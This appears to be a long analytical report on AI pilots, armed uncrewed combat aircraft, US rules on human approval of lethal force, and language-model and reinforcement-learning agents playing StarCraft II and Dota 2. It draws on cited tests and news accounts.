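These F-16s serve a DARPA programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, or AIR. James Valpiani, who managed it until July 2026, described the plan to Aerospace America. The AI pilots will begin with dogfights, as human trainees do. They will then fight single opponents at increasing distances, first within visual range and later beyond it. After that they will fight two against two and finally four against four, which Valpiani said takes a new human pilot perhaps one to two years to learn. At some point they will also face jamming and simulated missiles. DARPA has put more than $132 million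 into AIR and plans to pass the resulting AI to the collaborative combat aircraft programme.

Valpiani told Aerospace America that the X-62A's AI pilots had worked with "perfect" information and that all earlier American research had substituted some kind of simulation for what a pilot really experiences. HAVE HEAT had used a live sensor three months before, so he was probably referring to DARPA's own flights, or to combat as a whole, including weapons and communications. VENOM aircraft carry the same sensors and radios as the rest of the fleet, which should make the results easier to apply to service aircraft.

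### The Gripen E trials

Sweden started with missile combat. In May and June 2025, Saab flew its Gripen E fighter with Centaur, an AI pilot that the German company Helsing trained by self-play. Helsing (2025) says that the human pilot switched Centaur on and gave it full control of the aircraft's manoeuvres, while a safety pilot could take over at any time. Centaur signalled when to shoot, but the human pilot decided whether to do so.

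There were three flights, the last on 3 June. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports that only the third used a real opponent, a Gripen D with a human pilot. It also describes the Gripen E's pilot as carrying out Centaur's commands, whereas Helsing and Saab (2025) both say the aircraft gave control to Centaur. The companies were closer to the test but had a product to promote.

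Centaur got its target data from the Gripen's own sensors and from a radar aircraft that supported both sides. The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that in some runs the testers cut off the command-and-control data to see whether Centaur could manage without it. The missiles were simulated. These flights took place almost a year before HAVE HEAT and were a harder test of how AI handles information than the X-62A's dogfights.

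Helsing claims that Centaur has "human-level capabilities" for controlling aircraft in complex missions. Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive who flew with it, said a human was no longer certain to win. Neither company published a score. Even with a score, one flight against one crewed aircraft could not establish human-level skill, although it can show that the software works in a real fighter.

Saab has since flown its own AI pilot. Airforce Technology reported in 2026 that the AI had controlled a Gripen E in scenarios beyond visual range, after training in what Saab calls its AI Fighter Pilot Academy. The report relies on Saab's account and does not mention an opponent, a result or who was aboard. It is still useful evidence that an aircraft manufacturer can now train an AI pilot itself instead of buying one from a specialist.

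### From the simulator to the sky

The simulation-to-reality gap is the drop in performance when a program trained in simulation has to handle real physics, sensors and opponents. Each of the three can cause a drop on its own, and tests have covered them at different times.

| Test | Opponent | How the AI knew where it was | Weapons | People aboard | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Human in a simulator | Exact data from the simulator | Simulated gun | None | DARPA, Johns Hopkins APL |
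| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Data sent by the F-16 | None fired | Two pilots | Air Force and DARPA, through Kohler and Defense News |
| Gripen E with Centaur, 2025 | Crewed Gripen D on the third flight | Own sensors and a radar aircraft | Simulated missiles | A pilot | Helsing, Saab |
| HAVE REMY, announced 2026 | Simulated missiles | Simulation | Simulated missiles | Pilots on standby | Lockheed Martin, through Army Recognition |
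| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Crewed T-38 | Infrared pod on the X-62A | None fired | A safety pilot | Lockheed Martin, Kohler |
| First VENOM AI flight, July 2026 | None mentioned | Not applicable | None mentioned | A test pilot | DARPA, U.S. Air Force |
| Gripen E with Saab's AI, reported 2026 | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Saab, through Airforce Technology |

Engineers have made the most progress with physics. No simulator matches an aircraft exactly, and a program that depends on the simulator's errors will fly badly outside it. Engineers can vary the simulated conditions at random during training, as the HAVE REMY team did, so that the program can't rely on any single set. They can also use flight data to correct the simulator. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that flights of the X-62A quickly produce data that engineers use to improve both the algorithms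 and their models of the aircraft.

Engineers can also give the AI less to control, so that lower-level control systems compensate for many of the differences between the simulated aircraft and the real one. In Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Demonstrates AI For Air-To-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024), an AI flew an L-29 training jet against a virtual opponent by choosing only heading, speed and altitude. PHANG-MAN set the stick, rudder and throttle positions itself, so those differences would have affected it more.

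More training alone does not close the gap. Helsing's Antoine Bordes estimated that by its third flight Centaur had the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's experience, gained in a few hours of computing. But if the simulator is wrong about how a sensor loses a target in cloud, the program will learn that error however long it trains.

Of the differences between trials and combat, the opponent's behavior has been tested least. In every flight against a crewed aircraft, the other pilot belonged to the same test team and followed its safety rules. Nobody has reported a human pilot fighting the same AI day after day, with time to study its behavior and freedom to use any tactics.

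### Why missile combat is harder to learn

Missile combat needs less precise flying than a dogfight and allows more time for each decision, which helps explain how Saab and Helsing got from an idea to live flights in less than six months. But missile combat is harder to learn, because the consequences of a decision come much later.

PHANG-MAN's training shows the problem in numbers. Its method counts a reward slightly less for every step that the program has to wait for it:

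weight of a later reward = 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of steps until it arrives

At 50 steps a second, a reward that comes one second after an action keeps about 61 per cent of its value. That is enough for learning to use a gun, since a hit follows within moments of good aim. After ten seconds the reward keeps less than 1 per cent. If a missile takes 30 seconds to arrive, the reward for a hit shrinks to about one part in 3.5 million of its original value, so training would barely encourage the program to fire.

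Engineers can reduce this problem, but each solution has a drawback. If the program made ten decisions a second, the same reward would keep about 5 per cent of its weight, though the program would react more slowly to an incoming missile. Engineers can also discount later rewards less, but then the program has to determine which of many earlier actions led to the reward. Extra rewards for good positions would also help, if the designers know what a good position is. That is fairly clear in a dogfight, where pilots have long agreed on the value of being behind the opponent. At long range, it depends on fuel, height, both sides' missiles and what each side can detect.

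Distance also magnifies sensor errors. A one-degree error misplaces a target 3,000 feet away by about 52 feet, and a target 50 kilometres away by almost 900 metres. The program has to combine readings over time, act on a guess, and sometimes manoeuvre just to get a better reading. An AI pilot trained on exact positions has not needed to learn any of this.

The simulator also has to model sensors and the missiles of both sides, and the enemy keeps the performance of its real missiles secret. *BVR Gym* (2024) is an open training environment for beyond-visual-range combat, built on the same flight simulator as AlphaDogfight. *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2023) proposed using self-play to learn every tactic in missile combat and eventually outperform a real pilot. It also notes that even fights that end at close range usually begin at longer range, so an AI that excelled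 only at dogfighting might be shot down before it got close enough to dogfight.

Missile combat is rarely one-on-one either. Two aircraft can share what they see and attack from different directions, but they have to avoid shooting at the same target or at each other. DARPA plans to reach four-against-four fights only at the end of AIR. In July 2026, Valpiani's successor, Patrick Highland, still described dominance in such fights as an opportunity the programme now had.

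## Armed uncrewed aircraft and how much they decide

None of the AI pilots on the X-62A, the VENOM F-16s or the Gripen E has fired a live weapon. Several uncrewed jets have fired live weapons, and their software has mostly decided how to fly to a firing position. In the cases where a manufacturer has explained who approved the shot, a person did.

### Two missile shots in late 2025

The Kizilelma shot down its target at the end of November 2025, off Sinop on Turkey's Black Sea coast. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye becomes 1st to add unmanned fighter jet to military inventory* (2026) reports that the aircraft's radar, from the Turkish company Aselsan, tracked the jet-powered target. The Strategist likens the Turkish missile it fired to the American AIM-120. *Turkey's Kızılelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup* (Yaylali, 2025) describes the shot as the aircraft's first hit on an airborne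 target beyond visual range.

Within weeks the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed in Australia, fired an AIM-120 missile at a target drone over the Woomera test range and hit it. An operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft, first took charge of the MQ-28. The crew of an F/A-18F Super Hornet detected, identified and tracked the target and sent the data to both aircraft. The MQ-28 used the data to manoeuvre for a shot, and the operator on the Wedgetail gave it permission to fire.

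The Turkish test is better evidence about sensing, because the Kizilelma didn't need another aircraft to detect the target. The Australian test shows more clearly who decided what, with people identifying the target and choosing to shoot while the MQ-28 worked out how to reach a firing position. Firing on another aircraft's data lets the shooter keep its own radar off and stay harder to detect, but The Strategist suspects that the MQ-28 relied on the Super Hornet partly because it had no radar of its own.

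Baykar's account doesn't make clear what role a human played in the Kizilelma's shot. The Strategist inferred that an F-16 crew member probably authorised it, which is reasonable for an early test with a live missile. The test also didn't show that the aircraft could recognise an enemy, because its radar locked on to the only target in the test area and didn't have to distinguish a hostile fighter from an airliner.

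### Bombs and longer-range missiles

The Kizilelma has since attacked surface targets. On 11 July 2026, it launched a supersonic missile from more than 120 kilometres away and hit a target at sea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Bayraktar KIZILELMA completes supersonic missile firing test*. This is Baykar's own account, and it covers the missile's range and the aircraft's ability to carry it. It does not establish whether a person or a program chose the target.

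Boeing has disclosed more about the MQ-28's first bomb drop, at the US Navy's Point Mugu range in California. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon*, report that the aircraft flew itself to a suitable release point while trying to limit its exposure to simulated threats. A Boeing operator on the ground then authorised the attack. New Atlas' *Boeing’s Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California* adds that the aircraft could not release the bomb without this authorisation, so the limit did not depend on the operator's vigilance.

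The MQ-28 made a real tactical choice here, because a release point that suits the bomb may endanger the aircraft. But the threats were simulated, and people had chosen the target. It is also unclear whether the bomb hit. New Atlas describes it as on target, while UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drone drops bomb in US for first time* (2026) reports that Boeing did not say.

On 15 July 2026, the US Air Force announced the first missile shot by one of its new uncrewed fighters. Anduril's YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert, according to Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)*, which also notes that human operators remain responsible for authorising force in the programme. The launch is good evidence that the aircraft can carry and fire the missile safely, but weak evidence of tactical skill, because a launch can succeed even if people have set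 up the whole engagement.

### The American programme

The YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A are the first two aircraft in the US collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) programme. Both began flying in 2025, the YFQ-42A in August. The Air Force kept largely secret which companies were writing the mission autonomy software until February 2026, when it confirmed they were Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Collins' program, Sidekick, flew on the YFQ-42A that month, and Shield AI's Hivemind flew on the YFQ-44A on 24 February.

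The first version has modest initial tasks, which FlightGlobal (2026) describes as using air-to-air weapons, taking instructions from pilots in other aircraft and sending them sensor data. Ryan Bunge of Collins said at the time that his company was concentrating on "aviating and navigating" and would move quickly to tactics. Shield AI had a head start on tactics because Hivemind had already flown the X-62A in its 2023 dogfights.

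The Air Force wants to change the software without changing the aircraft. It owns a common standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, for connecting mission software to an aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents the standard as protection against dependence on one supplier. In February, Anduril and Shield AI demonstrated a software change during a single flight of the YFQ-44A. Shield AI's Hivemind flew a series of test tasks, and then Anduril's mission software took over and flew the same tasks.

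The standard also means that an aircraft's present behaviour is a poor guide to its later behaviour. An aircraft that needs human approval for every shot in 2026 could receive software in 2030 that requires it less often. Judging how autonomous these aircraft are requires knowing which software they carry and what their operators allow it to do.

In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both designs into production. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the awards came four months ahead of schedule. The production aircraft are called the FQ-42 and FQ-44, without the Y that marks a prototype. In February the programme's head, Timothy Helfrich, had expected to select an aircraft and its mission software by the end of the year. The Air Force instead bought both aircraft and extended the software competition.

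Six companies now hold basic software contracts. Three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, are competing in two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives its crews a combat capability they find useful. The aircraft have gone into production before the Air Force has chosen the software that will make their tactical decisions.

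The planned numbers have grown as well. In June the Air Force wanted more than 150 combat-ready aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. By September it was planning for at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). General Atomics has since brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help it build its aircraft faster (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*). These orders show that the Air Force expects the aircraft to be useful. They could be useful even if their software decided very little, because a drone that carries extra missiles and goes where a pilot sends it would still add to a fighter's firepower.

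In October an F-22 pilot commanded a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that he sent broad tactical instructions, and the aircraft's software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. The test went further than the YFQ-42A's February flight, in which the commands came from the ground, but the F-22 pilot had only one drone to manage. The Air Force wants a single pilot to direct several while flying his own aircraft.

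### Why connecting the AI is harder than making it

Eglin Air Force Base in Florida has been testing that arrangement with two XQ-58s, uncrewed jets roughly the size and layout of a CCA. Aerospace America (2026) reports how Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot with the base's test squadron, described the work. The team started with basic navigation and safety checks, then moved on to one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range, using both scripted bots and programs trained by reinforcement learning. Most recently, an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58s in a two-against-two exercise.

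That exercise was meant mainly to measure the pilots' workload. A pilot directing two drones has to know what each is doing and what it will do next, while still flying and fighting. The team recommended ways for a cockpit to display this information.

McMullen said that making the AI agents had been easier than fitting them to older hardware, to data links, and to requirements written without autonomy in mind. For instance, a data link meant to update a pilot's display may report a target's position too seldom for a learned controller, or omit data that the controller always had in training. A person can often fill such gaps from experience, but a program may act on old or missing data as if it were current and complete.

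If McMullen is right, better AI models will speed up the arrival of these aircraft less than the models' progress in simulators suggests. Even when an agent can be trained in a day, it can't be used until engineers connect it to a radio. New designs avoid part of the problem. Anduril's chief engineer for the YFQ-44A said the company had deliberately not built it as a remotely piloted drone with a stick and throttle on the ground. The aircraft still has to exchange data with fighters that are decades older, however.

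His remark could also reflect the limits of the tests at Eglin, where the shots were simulated and the test team controlled the conditions. The agents may have seemed easy to make because they had not yet faced a determined enemy. A weakness in tactics may not show up until an opponent looks for it, whereas integration problems show up on the first flight.

Fitting a new bomb or missile to an aircraft takes time because engineers must first check that the weapon will separate cleanly and not strike the aircraft. Colonel Alec Spencer, who runs the Air Force office responsible for these checks, wants to rely more on computer models and comparisons with similar aircraft. In urgent cases, he would accept an 80 per cent solution, with the remaining risk clearly described, instead of waiting for 99.9 per cent. This would arm uncrewed aircraft sooner, but it would not improve their ability to decide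 when to use the weapons.

### What the American directive requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects a number of news reports that say it does. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may satisfy this by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and no one has to control the weapon by hand. What counts as appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation.

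People who work on CCAs describe a stricter rule. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, who helps manage the programme for Air Combat Command, said on the same panel as McMullen that the directive requires humans to keep control of lethal decisions. He said that in practice software may identify a threat and recommend an attack, but an operator confirms that the target is hostile and authorises the weapon. McMullen's team requires its agents to request authorisation even for simulated shots.

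The Congressional Research Service's reading is closer to the directive's text. Requiring human approval for every shot is therefore the Air Force's choice, and it could change that policy without a change in the directive, as long as the new weapon passed the required reviews.

Under those reviews, three senior officials must approve the project before formal development begins, and three must approve the finished system before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but a recent law requires the department to tell Congress when he does.

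The directive also requires the weapon to complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, it must be tested again. This retesting requirement is in tension with the Air Force's wish to update mission software quickly. If engineers retrained an AI pilot overnight to counter a new enemy tactic, it would be a changed system, and retesting it could take much longer than retraining it.

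The department last revised the directive in January 2023, and ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) described its core as unchanged since the first version in 2012. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September 2026, so some of the 2023 requirements may no longer be in force. The memorandum calls for systems that respect the chain of command and for removing "unnecessary barriers" to rapid use of AI.

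Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, objected to the haste a week later. Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the new version would prevent weapons from attacking American troops or local civilians. He also worried that an enemy might cause such an attack deliberately. American forces depend on bases in other countries, and a host country could close those bases if an enemy caused a hastily fielded weapon to kill civilians. On this argument, weaker testing would create a military risk as well as an ethical one.

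Written rules also depend on people to apply them. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are separate from Directive 3000.09. But the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts, while the Pentagon was setting up a new command for autonomous warfare.

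Suppliers have tried to set their own limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, among other issues. The June memorandum directs agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. A supplier that disagrees with how its software is used would have to object before signing a contract.

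### What manufacturers say they want

Nearly all Western manufacturers promise that a person will stay in charge, as Dassault does for its planned drone. After the MQ-28 dropped its bomb, Colin Miller of Boeing said such aircraft could adapt quickly to new missions while leaving control firmly with human operators, according to Panorama's *Il drone da combattimento di Boeing supera un nuovo test*. The Strategist expects European countries to let their CCAs fire only with human permission, at least at first.

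These promises suit what the companies sell. Boeing's customer, for instance, is an air force that wants supervised aircraft. The promises are therefore better evidence of current demand than of what the companies would build if an air force asked for something else.

By contrast, Baykar's plans for autonomous interception include, on The Strategist's reading, letting the Kizilelma decide for itself when to launch missiles. Newdick writes that the American aircraft are designed to work with crewed fighters, whereas the Kizilelma is an independent fighter that can also work in a team. But Baykar hasn't publicly demonstrated that the current Kizilelma can choose and attack a target unaided.

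Foreign buyers of the Kizilelma will operate it under their own rules, and Turkey may have little influence over those rules. Indonesia signed the first export contract in May 2026, for 12 aircraft, with deliveries from 2028 and an option for four more fleets. The Strategist says the aircraft may appeal to countries that are less strict about requiring human permission.

No treaty would stop such a buyer. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but the US government does not support one. The United Nations had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026. According to Just Security, governments failed to reach one partly because they still can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

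### Will jamming end human approval?

If an aircraft needs a remote operator's permission to fire, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the radio link. Aircraft that may fire without permission do not have this weakness, and opponents of an air force that has them will be tempted to copy it. American officials have said they might be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if competitors do.

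The war in Ukraine offers some evidence that drones have begun to choose and attack targets on their own. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, an attack drone that Russia first used in February 2025, as able to find and strike targets without an operator. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* gives two cases from the summer of 2026. A Ukrainian developer claimed that ten drones lost their communications link and chose targets with onboard AI, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its wreckage contained cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself.

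Each claim comes from a party to the war. If the drone had no antenna, nobody was steering it, but it could have used its cameras to reach a place someone had picked before launch rather than choosing its own victims. Even if all three accounts are accurate, they concern small drones that attack people and vehicles on the ground and don't come back. A state may accept mistakes from a cheap weapon over a front line that it would not accept from a jet fighter near civilian air routes.

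The main reply to the jamming argument is that a person can often approve the attack before the link fails. Homing missiles already work this way. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final targets by hand, and the drones could adjust their course even after losing the signal. The Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, can also keep pursuing a target its operator has chosen after the connection is lost.

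Approval can also come from nearby. The MQ-28's operator sat in another aircraft, and the YFQ-44A took its orders from an F-22. A shorter link is much harder to jam, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance:

signal strength ∝ 1 ÷ distance²

A fighter 20 kilometres from the drone delivers a signal 100 times as strong as the same transmitter would from 200 kilometres, so a jammer in a given place would need 100 times the power to drown it out.

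Neither method covers every case. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is uncertain whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that seem to belong to the group the commander approved. The problem is worse with aircraft, because enemy fighters flying at 300 metres per second could travel 360 kilometres in 20 minutes, and the drone might have no way to tell whether the fighters it finds are the ones its commander meant.

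Relying on a crew in a nearby fighter for approval puts that crew within reach of the enemy, which is one of the risks uncrewed aircraft are supposed to avoid. The fighter can stay some way back, but the link weakens with each extra kilometre. An air force could also order its drones to return when they lose contact. This would preserve human approval at the expense of some missions, and how long the air force kept the order would depend on how many missions it lost.

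### Will speed end it?

The argument that human approval takes too long is strongest at close range. Suppose two aircraft fly towards each other at 300 metres per second each, and a person needs ten seconds to approve a shot. In that time, the aircraft get 6 kilometres closer. If they start 50 kilometres apart, that is 12 per cent of the distance, and the drone can request approval before the target comes within range. If they start one kilometre apart, they pass each other in less than two seconds. A drone in a dogfight would therefore need permission to attack that opponent before the fight began, and a pilot could give that permission in one sentence.

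Numbers may strain human approval more than speed does. One operator working through targets in order can manage only so many:

shots approved = time available ÷ time per approval

An operator who has one minute and needs ten seconds for each decision can approve attacks on six targets. If 20 missiles are heading for his base, he won't have time to approve attacks on the other 14. He could instead approve the whole group at once, which carries little risk of hitting the wrong thing when the targets are incoming missiles. Approving attacks on 20 aircraft as a group is riskier if one of them might be an airliner.

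An overloaded operator may also start approving whatever the machine proposes. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran in early 2026, with help from AI systems. Approvals can pile up quickly at that rate, which averages one target about every 86 seconds across the whole force, though many people shared the work and the average doesn't show that anyone rushed a decision. The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. McMullen would also like to be able to question an AI agent after a mission about why it acted as it did, as instructors question a pilot.

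People also misidentify targets, so human approval doesn't guarantee that a weapon is aimed at the right target. Ramos (2026), who served in a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, still argues for human judgment in *We Shot the Wrong People*. The missile tests so far don't show whether a machine would misidentify fewer targets, because none is known to have required the aircraft to tell a hostile target from a harmless one.

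## Commanding forces in strategy games

A StarCraft II player directs dozens of units across a mostly hidden map in real time. Researchers use such games to study command, the third layer of a combat system's work, because they can replay the same war thousands of times without hurting anyone. Systems trained by reinforcement learning reached the level of top human players in 2019, after far more practice than any general could get. Language models have mostly beaten the game's built-in opponents, but ordinary code moved many of the troops, and the game probably paused for each decision.

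### How a scripted bot plays

Each player gathers minerals and gas, spends them on workers, buildings and soldiers, and tries to destroy the enemy's base. A scripted bot starts with a build order, a fixed list of what to build and when. After that it follows triggers, which are conditions with an action attached. It builds more housing when there is room for fewer than seven more units, defends when enemies approach its base, and attacks when its army reaches a certain size.

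The bot carries out these rules perfectly. It never fails to train a worker on time, and it can give separate orders to many units at the same instant, which no human can do. Beginners lose to it mainly because they act slowly and leave money unspent.

The game has ten levels of built-in opponent, and the top three cheat, for example by seeing the whole map or collecting extra resources. Wu and Hu list five styles the opponent can play, including an early rush, an attack timed for a moment of advantage, and a slow build-up of the economy.

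People beat a bot that follows a fixed schedule by learning its habits. In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), one of the prompts for the language-model agent warns that the enemy will attack fiercely at three minutes, and that the agent should start producing soldiers by two and a half minutes. A human opponent who saw those preparations might attack earlier or wait, but a bot with a fixed schedule would attack at the same time anyway.

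An opponent can also exploit the bot's triggers. If the bot calls its army home whenever an enemy enters the base, a single fast unit can keep the whole army walking back and forth.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

AlphaStar, from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned StarCraft II by imitating human games and then playing against other versions of itself. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three races and placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. DeepMind limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, so speed alone does not explain this result.

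Each agent in an early version of DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft in two weeks of training. DeepMind also trained opponents, called exploiters, solely to find weaknesses in the main agents so that further training could remove them.

In December 2018 the professional StarCraft II player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz lost five games to AlphaStar, but in January 2019 he beat a newer version in a live match. He repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of its base, attacked, and lifted them out when its army arrived. AlphaStar kept turning its whole army around to deal with them, much as a badly written scripted bot would. Nobody had programmed this habit, and training equivalent to many human lifetimes of play had not removed it.

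OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight for control of a map. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI said the system trained on about 45,000 years of play over ten months. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes, and hand-written scripts made some of the system's decisions, such as which items to buy.

OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 competitive games, but 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times. Players had had more success against an earlier OpenAI bot for one-on-one Dota, which had beaten leading professionals in 2017. Some of them lured the computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map, and the bot failed to respond effectively while its defences fell. Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in superhuman Go programs.

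These results are the best evidence that a machine can learn to direct a force as well as experts do. They also depend on AlphaStar and OpenAI Five having practised in the same games they were tested in. A system for commanding real forces would have to practise in an approximate simulation of war, so it would face the same simulation-to-reality gap as the AI pilots.

### Turning the game into text

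Language models need far less practice to play StarCraft at all, because their training data includes a great deal of text about the game. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) introduced TextStarCraft II, an environment that several later projects built on.

The software first turns the state of the game into a written report on resources, units, buildings, work in progress, research and any visible enemies. It then condenses several reports into one summary. The model writes an overview of the situation, a guess at the enemy's strategy, suggestions, and finally a list of actions, such as building a cannon or training a particular soldier. A program finds these actions in the text and places them in a queue.

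Scripts place the cannon and pick which enemy each soldier shoots, so the model acts as a general whose staff and troops are scripted bots.

Ma and colleagues tested models from 2023 and early 2024 against level 5 of the built-in opponent. GPT-4 Turbo won 12 of 20 games, GPT-3.5 won 11 and Claude 2.1 won 3. The instructions mattered as much as the model. GPT-3.5 won no games at level 5 with a basic prompt, but won half with a prompt that led it through analysis and planning. Wu and Hu later improved on this agent's weak results at level 6.

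Ma and colleagues also argue that their agent reasons more sensibly than AlphaStar. They show one game in which AlphaStar failed to build defences against an air raid, and another in which the language model inferred from the enemy's buildings that an early attack was coming and recommended defences in time. The language model's written reasoning is easier to follow. But a few selected moments are weak evidence of overall strength, and AlphaStar reached a league that none of these agents has approached.

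### What several later agents achieved

Later projects raised the win rates considerably, and the table gives the main results. In most of them the agent played Protoss against Zerg, but StarEvolve's figures are averages over games between two armies of the same race. In the table, "probably" marks an inference from the timing or design of the test.

| Agent | Opponent | Games won | Did the game wait? | What ordinary code did |
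|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Built-in, level 5 | 11 of 20 | Probably | Placement, targeting and unit movement |
| Ma and colleagues, small trained model | Gold-league human | 5 of 10 | No | The same |
| StarEvolve, trained 7-billion-parameter model | Built-in, levels 6 and 7 | 72% and 73% | Probably | Gathering, automatic attacks, checking orders |
| HIMA, three small models and GPT-4o mini | Built-in, levels 6, 7 and 10 | 84%, 82% and 16% | Probably | Unit movement and fighting |
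| *Orak*, GPT-4o | Built-in | 100%, probably 4 of 4 | Probably | Details of a menu of 72 actions |
| EpicStar, GPT-4o mini | Built-in, levels 5 and 6 | 27 and 12 of 40 | Probably | The same as TextStarCraft II, with fewer fixed attack routines |

It is safer to compare these results by level number than by level name, because the papers use the names differently. Ma and colleagues use "Very Hard" for level 6, as do Wu and Hu, while Shen and colleagues use it for level 7, the strongest opponent that doesn't cheat. Shen and colleagues match levels by name when they compare their agent with GPT-3.5, so they compare their agent's score at level 7 with GPT-3.5's score at level 6.

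StarEvolve, the agent from Shen and colleagues, has the widest control over its units. Its planner writes orders in plain English, and its executor turns them into precise commands for individual units. Further checks send back orders that break the rules or cost too much. Shen and colleagues improved the model by training it on selected decisions from games the system had won.

Most of the skill came from the planner and the checks. The untrained model won 33 of 60 games at level 7 with both, 22 without the checks, and one without either. Even with both, more than half of the untrained model's decisions were invalid, and training cut that share to about 15 per cent. The checks include lists of advice written by people, such as when to build a second barracks, so part of what looks like the model's judgement is human expertise.

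StarEvolve also played on a small, flat map, where armies have little distance to cover and few places to hide. Its untrained version won 17 of 20 Protoss games against the Zerg at level 7 but only 14 of 20 at the easier level 6. Luck can easily produce a difference this large in 20 games, so it could also explain some of the differences between these agents.

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 12 video games, including StarCraft II. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro won all their StarCraft games against the built-in opponent. The newer GPT-5 won 25 per cent, while human beginners won 33 per cent.

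The scores are not enough to conclude that GPT-5 is a worse commander than GPT-4o. Their published spread fits just four games per model, of which GPT-5 would have won one and GPT-4o all four. If the two models were equally good and won five of the eight games between them, GPT-4o would win all four of its games by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The setup also favoured GPT-4o, because Park and colleagues chose the agent design for each game that had worked best with GPT-4o. With other designs, it won half its games or none.

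*Orak* also had models play each other, and their ranking changed. Minitron-8B, a small open model that never beat the built-in opponent, tied with GPT-4o for second place. Each pair met only once, so the ranking is rough, but it suggests that results against one fixed opponent may not predict results against others.

EpicStar, Wu and Hu's agent with a memory of winning games, had its best result at level 5, where it won 15 of 20 games with GPT-4 Turbo. At level 6, with GPT-4o mini, it won three of eight games against opponents that built up their strength first, one of eight against rushes and one of eight against timed attacks. It was weakest when it had to respond early, which is when a fixed plan is most likely to fail.

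### Who moves the soldiers

The division of labour between model and code affects the results more than the win rates show. The clearest evidence comes from HIMA, the system that *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (Ahn, Kim and Choi, 2025) describes. Three small models, trained on professional games, each propose a plan for the next three minutes. Each tends to propose different units, and GPT-4o mini combines the proposals into one plan.

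With the Protoss race, HIMA won 84 per cent of its games against the Zerg at level 6. With the Terrans, it won 6 per cent against the same opponent and none of its games against other Terrans. Ahn and colleagues attribute the weakness to the scripts that control individual units, since Terran soldiers need more careful handling in a fight. If they are right, good planning did little to help HIMA when the scripts controlled its units poorly.

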